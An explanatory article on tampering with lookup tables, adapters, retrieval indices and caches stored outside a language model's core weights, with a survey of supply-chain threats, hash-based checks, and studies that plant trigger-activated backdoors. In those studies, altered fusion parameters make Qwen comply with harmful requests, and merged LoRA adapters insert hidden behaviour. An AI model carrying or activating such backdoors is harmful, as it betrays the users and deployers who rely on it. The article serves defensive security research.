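# Tampering with AI model components stored outside the core weights

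## Which parts of a model are stored outside its core weights

Tampering with an externally stored model component means altering or replacing, without the owner's approval, a part of an AI system that is stored outside the model's main weights but still affects its output. The systems concerned are mostly large language models, which read text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute the next token from billions of learned numbers called parameters, or weights. A developer who releases a model publishes its weights as a set of files called a checkpoint. The main body of weights, excluding any separately stored parts, is called the backbone, or core weights.

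Cost is the main reason some parts of a model are stored outside its core weights. A model runs on graphics processors (GPUs), whose own memory is fast, small and expensive. The server around them has much more ordinary memory, called host memory, and even more space on disk. Both are cheaper, so data the computation needs only occasionally can move there. A company that wants fifty specialised versions of one model also saves a good deal of money by storing one copy of the model and fifty small files of differences.

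Components commonly stored outside the core weights include lookup tables, fusion parameters and adapters. A lookup table holds a large set of learned vectors (lists of numbers), and the model fetches a few rows for each token based on the last few tokens of the input. Fusion parameters are a small set of weights that transform the fetched rows and set how strongly they affect the computation. An adapter is a small file of weight changes, usually in LoRA (low-rank adaptation) form, that someone adds to a base model to specialise it for a task such as writing database queries.

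A retrieval index is a searchable store of documents and their vectors. The system picks passages from it and adds them to the model's input. Cached activations, or the KV cache, are the key and value vectors a model has already computed for some text. The server keeps them so it doesn't have to recompute them when the same text appears again.

| Component | What it holds | Typical size | Where it sits at run time | Who writes to it, and how often |
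|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | Learned vectors, addressed by the last few tokens | 202.8 GB in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (39.7% of the checkpoint); 51.2 GB in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (27.6%) | GPU memory, host memory, local disk, or another machine's memory | The developer, during training; read-only in service |
| Adapter | Changes to a base model's weights | About 160 MiB for a base model of 8 billion parameters | GPU memory, beside the base model | Anyone who fine-tunes a model; a new file for each version |
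| Retrieval index | Documents, and a vector for each passage | Depends on the collection; about 4 GB of vectors per million passages, at 1,024 four-byte numbers each | Memory or disk of a search server | The deployer, whenever documents change; indirectly, whoever writes the documents |
| Cached activations | Key and value vectors for text already processed | 890 bytes per token in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, or 89 MB for 100,000 tokens | GPU memory, host memory or solid-state disk | The serving software, with every request |

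Lookup tables of this kind are the newest of the four. Cheng, Zeng and colleagues (2026) proposed the design that the Chinese company DeepSeek now uses, called Engram, in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*. They argued that a model wastes computation when it rebuilds fixed knowledge it could look up, such as the name of a well-known person. Since a row's address depends only on the input tokens, the server can work out in advance which rows it will need and fetch them from slower memory while the earlier layers are still computing. They reported an overhead below 3% with a table of 100 billion parameters in host memory.

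Production models followed within months. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), gives 196 billion table parameters beside a backbone of 552 billion. For Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) gives 51 billion beside 125 billion. The sizes in gigabytes and the shares of the checkpoint come from Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Gate Decide*, who were looking for ways to compress the tables. (Engineers often quote the same tables as 189 and 47.7 GiB, a unit about 7% larger than the gigabyte.)

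Chen and colleagues also set every row to zero to measure how much the models depend on their tables. On PopQA, a test of questions about little-known people and works, DeepSeek's accuracy fell by 36.8 points from 52.4%, and Qwen's fell by 12.9 points from 39.6%. DeepSeek's answers were still well formed, but the facts in them were wrong. An attacker would choose something less crude than deleting a table, but the result suggests that a damaged table may not cause an obvious malfunction.

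Adapters are tiny by comparison and far more numerous. Hugging Face, the largest hub for open models, hosts hundreds of thousands of them, according to *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026). That study collected public adapters for a single Llama model and discarded files that lacked licence information, had shapes that did not fit the stated base model, or contained abnormally large or invalid numbers. The remaining 958 were all contributed by users. The 160 MiB in the table is the median adapter size for base models of 8 billion parameters, from a census of 24 November 2026 described in *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (2026).

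An adapter's size depends on a setting called rank. In *MinT* (2026), a rank-32 adapter for a 4-billion-parameter model took 252 MiB, about 3.3% of the size of the base weights, and the same adapter at rank 1 would take about 8 MiB. *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* cites a snapshot of 156,438 adapter repositories in which the top tenth drew 94.2% of downloads. A tampered copy of a popular adapter would therefore reach many people, while most of the other adapters probably get little scrutiny.

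Retrieval indices have no typical size, since a firm may index a hundred manuals or the whole web. The figure in the table is simple arithmetic and doesn't include the text of the passages. Unlike the other components, an index takes in other people's writing as part of its normal operation.

The figure for cached activations is near the low end. DeepSeek has worked for years to shrink them and reports a reduction of about 437-fold since its first model, which implies that the older design needed nearly 390 kB per token. The company keeps the long-lived part of the cache on solid-state disk or in host memory for at least 72 hours. It keeps a second, short-lived part for minutes in a pool that takes up a tenth of each machine's host memory.

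### How a component ships and where it runs

A component can be distributed with the core weights but stored separately when the model runs. Qwen's table ships inside the checkpoint files, so anyone who downloads the model gets the table and backbone together. vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, moves the table to host memory by default, according to its *Qwen3.8 Flash Next* guide. SGLang, another serving program, can keep the table in GPU memory, a locked region of host memory, or a file on a fast local disk, according to its own *Qwen3.8 Flash Next* guide. SGLang creates that file itself and rewrites all of it at every start.

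An adapter ships as its own file but runs in GPU memory next to the base model. KServe's *LoRA Adapters for LLMInferenceService* allows 50 to 500 MB of that memory for each adapter.

People who redistribute a model can also change its packaging. On Hugging Face, the uploader of a community version of *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* moved the table from the checkpoint to a separate "sidecar" file so that the model would fit on two consumer-sized GPUs of 64 GB each, with the table in host memory.

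These differences determine what a check covers. In *BadEngram*, a study of attacks on lookup tables, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) point out that someone can replace a separately shipped table without touching the backbone's files, whereas changing Qwen's table means changing the checkpoint. Comparing the whole download with Qwen's original would therefore expose an altered table, but comparing only the backbone would not. Neither check covers the working copy that the server later makes in host memory or on disk.

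LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day‑0 Support for DeepSeek‑V4.1* (2026) describes a layout in which all the GPUs of a server read one complete working copy of the tables in host memory. In *Placing LLM Lookup Tables by Per-Layer Prefetch Deadlines*, Huang and Liu (2026) let two running instances of the model share a copy in another machine's memory. They found that one step for 128 simultaneous conversations reads about 3,000 rows per layer, or 0.8 MB out of 100 GB. An altered row would have no effect until an input caused the model to read it.

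Further training may leave a table unchanged. SWIFT's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next Best Practice*, a guide to fine-tuning software, notes that LoRA training does not update Qwen's table, and that even full training leaves it frozen when the option to move it off the GPU is on. LMSYS likewise kept DeepSeek's tables frozen during reinforcement learning and left them out when copying updated weights to the serving engine. A developer who used these methods to train a model with a tampered table would pass on the altered rows intact, though the changed backbone might respond to them differently.

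### Supply chains, tampering and backdoors

A component's supply chain is the series of people and machines it passes through between its creation and its use. The publisher releases the component, the hub hosts it for download, and the deployer runs it in a service, but there are often more steps. For example, the sidecar version of Qwen's model went from Alibaba to a volunteer, who started from the official compressed release, compressed much of the backbone further and rearranged the table. It then went to Hugging Face, where anyone can download it. The volunteer states that the table's values are unchanged, but a deployer who wants to be sure has to compare them with Alibaba's.

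Tampering is any unapproved change along this chain. Swapping is a type of tampering in which someone replaces a component with another of the same format, such as a different table with the same number of rows or a different adapter for the same base model. Because the shapes match, nothing technical prevents the software from loading the substitute.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a particular phrase. Without the trigger, the model behaves much as before, so ordinary quality tests are likely to miss the backdoor. Researchers measure backdoors by their attack success rate (ASR), the share of test inputs on which the attacker's intended behaviour appears. If 200 test questions contain the trigger and the behaviour appears in 150 of the answers, the ASR is 75%.

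An attack success rate (ASR) means little on its own, because a model that misbehaves on every input has an ASR of 100% and would be found out in minutes. A useful report also gives the rate on inputs without the trigger, the model's score on ordinary tasks, and the access the attacker needed. Fogel and colleagues use "dormancy" to mean that a tampered model stays close to the clean model when the trigger is absent.

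### Four points at which a component can change

An attacker can first tamper with a component before it is published, by getting into the publisher's systems or corrupting the training data. The publisher of an adapter may be the attacker, since anyone can open an account on a hub and upload one. A retrieval index is built from documents, so anyone who can edit a wiki page that a company indexes can in effect edit the index.

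In distribution tampering, someone alters the component between the publisher and the deployer, whether on the hub, on a mirror site, or while repackaging it. Fogel and colleagues assume an attacker of this sort, who takes an openly released model, alters a restricted set of its parameters and passes the result on to other users. Whether that counts as distribution or source tampering depends on whom the user trusts. It is distribution tampering for a user who wanted DeepSeek's model, but source tampering for one who knowingly chose the repackager's version.

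The storage stage begins after the download, when files are on the deployer's own disks. NVIDIA's *LoRA Adapters*, the manual for a serving system called Dynamo, explains how to fetch adapters from a local path, cloud storage or Hugging Face and keep the downloads in a cache directory. This stage also includes saved caches of activations. The vLLM guide for Qwen describes a test in which the server restarted, read its saved cache back from disk and gave the same answers as before. These files remain after the process that wrote them ends, so their security depends on who else can write to that disk.

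At run time, the component is already in the service's memory and can be changed through the machine itself or through the service's controls. For example, vLLM can load a new adapter while running if the operator enables the feature. Its documentation warns that this carries security risks and restricts its use in production to an "isolated, fully trusted environment".

The four components differ in how easy it is to recognise an improper change. Nothing in normal service writes to a lookup table, so any difference between the table in memory and the published one is a fault or an attack. An index changes legitimately all the time, so telling an update from tampering requires a record of who approved each document. Tampering with a cache is harder still to recognise, because the cache changes with every request and has no published reference copy. The only way to check an entry is to compute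 it again, which is the work the cache exists to avoid.

### Hashes and signatures

Most integrity verification, which checks that a component is identical to the one its publisher approved, relies on a cryptographic hash. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, and the same file always gives the same string. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns "hello" into 64 characters that begin 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into 64 that begin 185f8db3. A 200 GB table also gives 64 characters, and changing a single number in it gives a different 64. No practical method is publicly known for building a second file with the same SHA-256 hash as a given one.

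A hash shows whether two files are the same, but not where the reference hash came from. If the publisher posts the hash on the same page as the file, whoever can replace the file can probably replace the hash too. To show where the hash came from, the publisher can use a private key to compute a digital signature over it. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that hash.

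Suppose the publisher signs a note containing a file's name and full hash, such as "greeting.txt: 2cf24dba…". If an attacker changes the file to "Hello", its hash no longer matches the note. If the attacker also updates the note, the signature no longer matches. The attacker then needs the private key, or has to persuade the deployer to accept a different public key. A signed manifest is a note like this that covers many files, and several formats for it exist.

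This check protects a component well during distribution, and also in storage if the deployer repeats it each time the software loads the file. It doesn't detect changes made at the source, because the publisher would unknowingly sign the altered component, or changes made to the working copy in memory after loading. It also can't verify a legitimately repackaged file. The sidecar file holds the same values as Qwen's checkpoint in a different arrangement, so its hash cannot match any that Alibaba published, and someone has to compare the values directly. For an index or a cache, the deployer would have to sign its own data.

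### What each kind of evidence can show

Four kinds of evidence bear on different questions about the risk. A controlled experiment shows that something is possible under stated conditions, and the result depends heavily on those conditions. Fogel and colleagues, for instance, assume that the deployer's software accepts the modified files, and they do not address how an attacker might get past a check. Their results describe what happens once an altered table is in place, but not how often anyone manages to put one there.

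An audit examines software that people actually run and may find, for example, that a server loads a component without checking it or that strangers can reach its controls. Unlike a laboratory experiment, an audit can show that real systems are exposed, but it does not by itself show whether anyone has exploited the flaw. The risk also depends on settings, since a dangerous feature that is off by default endangers only those who turn it on.

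Incident reports are the only evidence that an attack has happened. They are also the least complete source, because a victim has to notice the attack and be willing to talk about it. Backdoors are designed to be hard to notice, so a shortage of reports is weak evidence of safety.

Tests of verification show which alterations a given check would catch and how long the check takes. The results apply only to the alterations tested and the moment when the check runs. Fogel and colleagues supply a verifier that detects their own kind of tampering before the model loads, but it doesn't address what happens if someone changes a table later.

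## Experiments on lookup tables

An altered row can change an answer only through a short calculation inside the model. Most experiments on lookup tables interfere with one step of that calculation.

### How a row reaches the output

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. At every position in the text, it keeps a long list of numbers called the hidden state, which each layer reads and adds to. A model with a lookup table makes one extra addition to the hidden state at one or two layers. Cheng and colleagues designed this calculation, and the production models use it with small changes.

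At each position, the software takes the last two tokens, the last three and, in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the last four. Each of these short runs is called an n-gram. DeepSeek's model first merges tokens that differ only in details such as capitalisation, which shrinks its vocabulary from 129,280 entries to 99,092. Qwen's model uses the original tokens.

A hash function then turns each n-gram into a row number. It is designed only to spread n-grams quickly and evenly across the table and, unlike SHA-256, offers no security. Possible n-grams far outnumber rows, so unrelated phrases sometimes share a row. To limit the effect of these collisions, each n-gram length has eight hash functions, each with its own table, because two phrases that collide in one table rarely collide in all eight. The row numbers depend only on the tokens, so the same phrase maps to the same rows in every conversation.

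Next the model fetches the rows and joins them end to end into one vector, $\mathbf{e}_t$, where $t$ is the position in the text. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fetches 24 rows of 256 numbers at each of two layers, and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next fetches 16 rows of 160 numbers at one layer. Two learned matrices turn the result into a key, $\mathbf{k}_t = \mathbf{W}_K\mathbf{e}_t$, and a value, $\mathbf{v}_t = \mathbf{W}_V\mathbf{e}_t$. The value is the content that the memory contributes. The key helps decide how much of that content gets in. The model compares it with the hidden state to get a score, $s_t$, and turns the score into a single number called the gate, $\alpha_t$:

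$$s_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\hat{h}_{t,i}\,\hat{k}_{t,i}, \qquad \alpha_t = \sigma(s_t)$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_t$ is the hidden state, $d$ is its length, and a hat marks a vector rescaled to a standard size by RMSNorm. The model multiplies the two rescaled vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, so the score is a large positive number when they point the same way. The sigmoid function, $\sigma$, maps any number to between 0 and 1. For example, 0 becomes 0.5 and −3 becomes about 0.05. Finally, the model multiplies $\mathbf{v}_t$ by $\alpha_t$ and adds the result to $\mathbf{h}_t$, so a memory has a strong effect if it fits the context and little effect otherwise.

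The Qwen team calls its version an n-gram embedding layer in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*, but other researchers call it Per-Layer Embedding (PLE). Chen and colleagues list how the production models from Qwen and DeepSeek differ from the original Engram. Both keep four parallel copies of the hidden state, compute a separate gate for each, and take the signed square root of the score before applying $\sigma$. The original design uses a small filter to blend each position's contribution with a few earlier ones. Qwen's model keeps this filter, but DeepSeek's drops it. The fusion parameters are the matrices $\mathbf{W}_K$ and $\mathbf{W}_V$ and the weights of the filter and the rescaling steps. They make up a tiny share of the model, but every fetched row passes through them.

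Chen and colleagues recorded the gates in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as it answered the question "Who is the author of The Pianoplayers?" (Anthony Burgess). The gate was 0.035 at the word "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". In a sample of 115 million tokens of ordinary text, the two-token rows that the model read at "The" came up about half a million times, and those it read at "Pianoplayers" at most 15 times.

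The pattern held over 4,000 questions. Among two-token lookups at the earlier memory layer, rows that never came up in the sample accounted for 14% of lookups but 23% of the estimated effect on the layer's output. Tampering only with the rows for rare names would therefore change rows that have a large effect but that the model almost never looks up when processing ordinary text. A quality test on such text would probably miss the change.

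### How much the models depend on their tables

The losses on PopQA mentioned earlier came from setting every row to zero. This switches the mechanism off, because the model then adds nothing to its hidden state. Chen and colleagues ran the same test on three other question sets and found smaller losses.

| Question set | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with tables | Change in points when zeroed | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, with table | Change in points when zeroed |
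|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (little-known people and works) | 52.39% | −36.76 | 39.55% | −12.90 |
| TriviaQA (general trivia) | 82.78% | −14.37 | 75.44% | −9.74 |
| NQ-open (questions typed into a search engine) | 32.71% | −9.34 | 32.94% | −5.18 |
| CMMLU (many subjects, in Chinese) | 89.48% | −8.12 | 88.80% | −4.51 |

On PopQA, DeepSeek's model lost about 70% of its accuracy and Qwen's lost about a third. DeepSeek's tables hold nearly four times as many parameters as Qwen's, which may explain part of the gap, though the two models differ in many other ways.

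Lookup tables improve more than the recall of obscure facts. The Qwen team trained smaller models with and without a table, and the table raised the average score on nine benchmarks from 45.4% to 47.9%. The score on a test of competition mathematics rose more, from 32.5% to 37.3%. A damaged table could therefore also harm abilities that look unrelated to memory.

Milder damage reduces accuracy most on obscure facts. When Chen and colleagues compressed DeepSeek's tables from about eight bits per number to about one, accuracy on PopQA fell by 3.87 points overall, by 6.24 points on the quarter of questions about the least-known subjects, and by 1.51 points on the quarter about the best-known. They then used the compressed rows for only one part of the calculation at a time. Computing only the gates from them caused no measurable loss, while computing only the values from them caused as much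 loss as computing both. In these models, the content of a row matters far more than the exact setting of the gate.

### A backdoor in a small model

Modifying a table, unlike deleting it, can add behaviour that the developer never intended. In September 2026 Fogel and colleagues, of Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe, tested whether someone could hide a backdoor in this part of a model without changing the published core weights. Their attacker could change table rows, fusion parameters or both.

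The first experiments used a model of 14.2 million parameters, small enough to examine in detail. It has four layers, each with its own Engram tables. The model sorts sequences of 64 tokens into five classes rather than generating text, and the first token alone determines the correct class. Each test pair consisted of an input with the trigger and an otherwise identical input without it. An attack succeeded when the model put the input with the trigger into the attacker's chosen class even though its first token called for a different one. The main attacks ran three times with different random seeds, using 2,000 test pairs each time.

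Changing 72 table rows along with the fusion parameters gave an average ASR of 96.6%. The model chose the attacker's class for 0.1% of the trigger-free twins, and it classified 99.6% of ordinary inputs correctly. Changing only the fusion parameters still gave an average ASR of 90.3%, though the three runs ranged from about 85% to 97%.

Changing only the 72 rows worked much less well. Fogel and colleagues ran this once and reached 30.45%, below the success threshold they had set. They also changed about 39,000 rows together with the fusion parameters, which gave no higher ASR than changing 72 and lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs to 89.3%. The model read some of the 39,000 rows for every ordinary input they checked, but it read any of the 72 for only 42% of them. An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed therefore has a reason to change very little.

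One experiment tested how the backdoor worked by running the models with 72 altered rows on the same triggered inputs again and repairing one part of the memory calculation at a time.

| Repair | ASR |
|---|---|
| None | 96.60% |
| Fetch the rows that the trigger-free twin would have read | 0.13% |
| Restore the original contents of the fetched rows | 0.15% |
| Close the gates over the trigger | 0.32% |
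| Restore the memory's original contribution around the trigger | 0.08% |
| Compute the gate with the original fusion parameters, but keep the altered ones for the content | 95.07% |
| Compute the content with the original fusion parameters, but keep the altered ones for the gate | 8.90% |

The trigger remained in the input and the core weights could still process it, but it had almost no effect once the altered memory could no longer contribute. Conversely, when Fogel and colleagues copied the altered memory's contributions into the clean model, the ASR returned to 96.6%. They point out that this was largely to be expected, because the two models were identical everywhere else. The result mainly confirms that the experiment worked as intended.

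The last two rows of the table show what the fusion parameters had learned. Nearly all of the attack's effect came from the altered content, which the model's original gate let through. Separate training runs gave similar results. Attacks that changed only the parameters for computing the gate failed in all three runs, while those that changed only the parameters for shaping the content reached about 96% in two runs and failed completely in the third. This fits the compression results of Chen and colleagues, although they measured a very different model and task.

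Fogel and colleagues also combined parts from clean and altered models. An altered table with the original fusion parameters gave an ASR of 0.85%, and the original table with altered fusion parameters gave 0.10%. Restoring the table from a trusted copy would therefore have disabled this version of the attack, even if the deployer had not detected it. It would not stop the version that changes only fusion parameters.

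### The same attack on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next

Because sorting token sequences into five classes is very different from answering questions, Fogel and colleagues repeated the attack on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. This time they left the whole table unchanged and altered only the 32.8 million fusion parameters, which make up 0.019% of the model. The attack made the model comply with harmful requests that it normally refuses.

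Fogel and colleagues tested the altered models on requests held back from training, taken from two public collections, HarmBench and AdvBench. All the requests contained jailbreak wording, which the unaltered model almost always resisted. GPT-4o judged each answer. Fogel and colleagues then discarded answers that agreed to help but contained nothing usable, which removed 31% of the apparent successes on HarmBench and lowered the AdvBench success rate from 84.0% to 64.0%. A person read all 165 answers that the altered models gave to triggered requests and disagreed with GPT-4o on two.

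| Model and requests | Clean model, no trigger | Clean model, trigger | Altered model, no trigger | Altered model, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, HarmBench (115 requests) | 1.7% | 3.5% | 0.9% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, AdvBench (50 requests) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, HarmBench, different trigger (115 requests) | 2.6% | 7.8% | 0.0% | 67.0% |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat with an added memory module, HarmBench (88 requests) | 27.3% | 27.3% | 23.9% | 79.5% |

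Each row comes from a separately altered model. The backdoor trained on AdvBench requests also worked on HarmBench, where the ASR was 45.0% with the trigger and 2.5% without it, so its effect was not limited to the requests used in training.

These rates are much lower than in the small model, but an attacker may not need a high rate, because someone who knows the trigger can reword a request and try again. The results without the trigger suggest that the backdoor stays hidden, but the samples are small. The 0.9% rate is one compliant answer out of 115, and zero out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

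The test of ordinary ability was also small. On 100 factual questions without the trigger, the altered model got 84 right and the clean model 87, a difference that could easily be chance. Fogel and colleagues did not run the broad set of benchmarks that a careful deployer might use to compare a downloaded model with the original's published scores, so it is unknown whether such a comparison would expose the change.

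The rate was 47.8% with one trigger and 67.0% with another on the same requests, which suggests that the result depends a good deal on details of the attack. The final evaluation was run once for each condition, so how much the rate would vary between training runs was not measured.

The last row of the table deserves the least weight. DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat is an older model without a lookup table, so Fogel and colleagues added a small Engram module to it and trained only that module. The model was already easy to jailbreak, and the altered version answered 23.9% of the requests without any trigger. The backdoor did have a clear effect, with a triggered ASR of 82.8% on the 58 requests that the model refused in every other condition. However, the added module had served no purpose before the attack, and Fogel and colleagues compare the case to a malicious adapter rather than to tampering with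 a working table.

The study has limits beyond its assumption that the victim's software accepts the altered files. Fogel and colleagues mention that an attacker might instead change a table in a server's memory while the model is running, but they did not try it. The step-by-step repairs cover only the small model, so nobody has shown that the backdoor in Qwen works in the same way. They did not attack DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, whose tables are larger and carry more of its knowledge. They also did not alter a single table row in a production model. They did show that a developer can't vouch for a model of this kind by checking only the core weights, or only the core weights and the table.

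### Tables that developers mean to change

A row takes effect only when a particular phrase appears, so it is equally suited to correcting a fact and hiding a backdoor. Several researchers want to update tables after release.

In *EngramEdit*, Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026) updated facts in the model LongCat-Flash-Lite by rewriting only its n-gram embeddings, which play the same role as Engram's rows. For each new fact, they worked out what the memory would have to contribute for the model to give the new answer across several phrasings. They then spread the required change over the rows involved, making smaller changes to rows that the model often looks up when processing unrelated text.

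They tested the method on CounterFact, a collection of deliberately false statements. After 2,000 edits, the model gave the new answer on 99.5% of the edited prompts and on 97.0% of rewordings that the method had not seen. Its score on unrelated questions fell from 86.8% to 85.2%. After 5,000 edits, the model kept more than 96% of its average score on six general tests. To confirm that the edited rows were responsible, they switched off the changes for one fact at a time, and the model largely stopped giving the new answer. Switching off the same number of unrelated changes made no difference.

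Judging by these results, changing rows alone can redirect a model's answers very reliably when the target is a fact about a named subject. The table-only attack on the small model may have been weak because it is harder to override a class that the input's first token determines by changing a few rows. Cai and colleagues ran all their experiments on LongCat-Flash-Lite, which adds its embeddings together without a gate, so their figures may not carry over to DeepSeek's or Qwen's models.

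The method inserts a false statement as easily as a true one, and the change barely affects results on the usual tests. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this risk and recommend verifying each update, allowing only authorised people to edit, and auditing the effects.

Wu (2026), in *Delta N-gram*, took a more cautious approach with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Wu's system stores every change in a separate patch and leaves the published table intact. The model reads the sum of the two, so clearing the patch restores the original model exactly. A small extra network of 4.1 million parameters reads new text and determines what to write to the patch, so the system can keep writing while people use it. Wu contrasts this with ENGRAFT, which also keeps its changes to Qwen's model in a removable layer but trains the rows directly.

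The patch stayed numerically stable through 35,000 consecutive writes, but the model learned little from it. On 448 test questions from seven tasks, the model gave 12 fewer correct answers than before, and it recalled only about a quarter of the examples it had stored. It did better on 64 news events, where it predicted later text more accurately with the memory of earlier reports on the same event than with an empty memory.

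Wu found that, as a side effect, the writes shifted the model's internal representations of general inputs about 1.6 times as much as an earlier method that trained the table directly. On mathematical text, almost all of the shift in the layer that reads the table came from eight rows. Nearly every example in the tasks used the same formatting, so nearly every write changed these rows, until their patches were 4 to 12 times the size of the original contents. Setting those eight patches to zero removed more than 98% of this shift, but also removed their benefit on such text.

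A crude change to a commonly read row causes widespread disruption, which an inspector can notice and trace to that row. A change to a rarely read row doesn't cause such disruption, so it is harder to detect.

Li (2026), in *User as Engram*, goes furthest and rewrites the table for every request. The design stores each user's personal facts, such as their doctor's name, as a small set of replacement rows, about 88 KB for 100 facts. When a request arrives, the server saves the original rows, replaces them with the user's, runs the model and then restores the originals.

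Li tested the idea on four models of up to 1.22 billion parameters, trained for the purpose. Writing a user's facts as rows left the model's performance on unrelated text unchanged to four decimal places. Storing them in an adapter for each user did about 33,000 times as much damage to performance on that text. The rows were worse at recall. With 100 facts stored, the model's top guess was right for 68% of them when the question used the exact stored wording, and a reworded question worked only if Li had also written rows for that wording. The model also could not combine facts stored as rows, for example to work out where a user's doctor practises from two separate statements.

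Li also tracked the gate while writing facts. At the relevant phrase, it went from almost closed, at 0.02, to 0.99 after the write. The key comes from the same row as the content, so a rewritten row can open its own gate. In the small model that Fogel and colleagues attacked, the gates over the trigger were already about 0.57 before the attack. The attack raised them in one run and lowered them in the other two, most likely because they were already open enough not to matter. A gate that starts nearly closed may therefore give less protection than its low value suggests.

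With designs like these, a difference between the running table and the published one may come from a correction, something the model has learned, or the facts of whoever sent the latest request, rather than from a fault or an attack. Wu's design still allows the published table to be checked, because it stays intact and only the patch needs separate control. In Li's design, the table in memory matches the published one only between requests, and if a request failed before the server restored the original rows, one person's facts could stay in place for the next. A deployer would need a record of which rows each write was allowed to change and who authorized it. Only Cai and colleagues recommend restricting who may write to the table, and none of the three systems was tested against unauthorized writes.

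## Experiments on adapters, and tests that screen them

An adapter changes the model's calculation at every token, whereas an altered row in a lookup table takes effect only when a particular phrase comes up. Hardly anyone replaces a lookup table on purpose, but developers often download and swap adapters, many of them from people they know nothing about.

### How LoRA works

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices, grids of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. Conventional fine-tuning adjusts every number in them. LoRA leaves the original matrix, $\mathbf{W}$, as it is and learns a correction in the form of two thin matrices, $\mathbf{B}$ and $\mathbf{A}$:

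$$\mathbf{W}' = \mathbf{W} + \mathbf{B}\mathbf{A}$$

If $\mathbf{W}$ has $m$ rows and $n$ columns, then $\mathbf{B}$ has $m$ rows but only $r$ columns, and $\mathbf{A}$ has $r$ rows and $n$ columns, where $r$ is the rank. The product $\mathbf{B}\mathbf{A}$ has the same shape as $\mathbf{W}$, so the two can be added entry by entry. When the model multiplies an input $\mathbf{x}$ by the corrected matrix, $\mathbf{A}$ reduces $\mathbf{x}$ to $r$ numbers, $\mathbf{B}$ expands them into a correction of length $m$, and the model adds that correction to $\mathbf{W}\mathbf{x}$.

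Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, has 1,536 × 1,536 matrices, which hold 2,359,296 numbers each. At rank 16, $\mathbf{A}$ and $\mathbf{B}$ each hold 16 × 1,536 = 24,576 numbers, and their total of 49,152 is about 2.1% of the matrix they correct. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the matrices are 3,584 × 3,584 and hold about 12.8 million numbers each, while $\mathbf{A}$ and $\mathbf{B}$ together hold 114,688, or 0.9%.

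This saving limits a LoRA correction to fairly simple changes. At rank 1, every row of $\mathbf{B}\mathbf{A}$ is a multiple of one row, and at rank 16 every row is a mixture of the same 16. Even so, most experiments found that an adapter has room for hidden behaviour alongside its proper task, although one group working with image models did run into the limit.

Serving software can keep $\mathbf{A}$ and $\mathbf{B}$ in their own file and apply them only to the requests that need them. A user can also merge an adapter by adding $\mathbf{B}\mathbf{A}$ to $\mathbf{W}$ once and saving the result. Corrections from several adapters add up in the same way, which is convenient for both ordinary users and attackers.

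### Why people install adapters from strangers

Researchers who study backdoors in whole models have to explain why anyone would download a language model from an unknown account when Meta and Alibaba publish well-tested ones for free. *LoRATK* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) argues that adapters remove this difficulty. An adapter offers something the official model lacks, such as better answers to medical questions or a fictional character's manner, and is easy to try. *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that an adapter for Llama-2-7B takes about 10 MB, compared with 14 GB for the model itself. Since no adapter publisher has a reputation like Meta's, users have got used to trying whatever looks promising. Many of them run models on their own computers, where no company monitors the output.

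People who generate images do the same. *When LoRA Betrays* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes that a single popular adapter on Civitai, a site for sharing image models, can be downloaded hundreds of thousands or even millions of times.

A small minority of adapters draws nearly all the downloads, so an attacker who uploads one new adapter would probably wait a long time for a victim. That gives the attacker a reason to start from adapters that people already want.

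### Adding a backdoor to existing adapters

*The Philosopher's Stone* by Dong and colleagues, presented at the security conference NDSS in 2025, was the precursor of this line of work. Its attacks targeted adapters for models that use software tools, for instance by making the model issue a command that downloads malicious software. According to Liu, Zhong and colleagues, one of its two methods needs the adapter's training data, and the other needs some knowledge of what the adapter is for. An attacker would therefore have to repeat part of the work for each new task.

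In a 2024 study, Liu, Liu and colleagues trained backdoors directly into two adapters for Llama-2-7B, one for programming and one for mathematics. One backdoor made the model mention a chosen company when a user asked about a different one. The chosen company's name appeared in 85% of the relevant answers with the programming adapter and 92.5% with the mathematics adapter, and in none with the clean versions. The altered programming adapter still solved 19.4% of problems in a standard test, compared with 19.8% for the clean adapter and 17.4% for the model without any adapter, so a user who tested it would have found that it still improved the model's programming.

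The group then removed parts of the altered mathematics adapter. Removing one set of matrices cut the rate from 92.5% to 35%, while the mathematics score stayed at about 30%. The backdoor and the useful skill seem to have been stored largely in separate parts of these adapters, which makes it feasible to train them separately.

LoRATK (*Findings* of EMNLP 2025) builds on this. Liu, Zhong and colleagues trained one adapter that contained only a backdoor and added its weights to existing task adapters, with no further training. The attacker needs a public base model, a public adapter and examples of the behaviour to be planted, but no access to the victim's systems. They tested the method on two base models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, and on ten tasks: eight tests of commonsense reasoning, one of medical knowledge and one of programming. The backdoors came from a public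 benchmark and had three aims, including making the model answer requests it should refuse. The group reports that the merged adapters kept both the useful skill and the backdoor "to a reasonable level".

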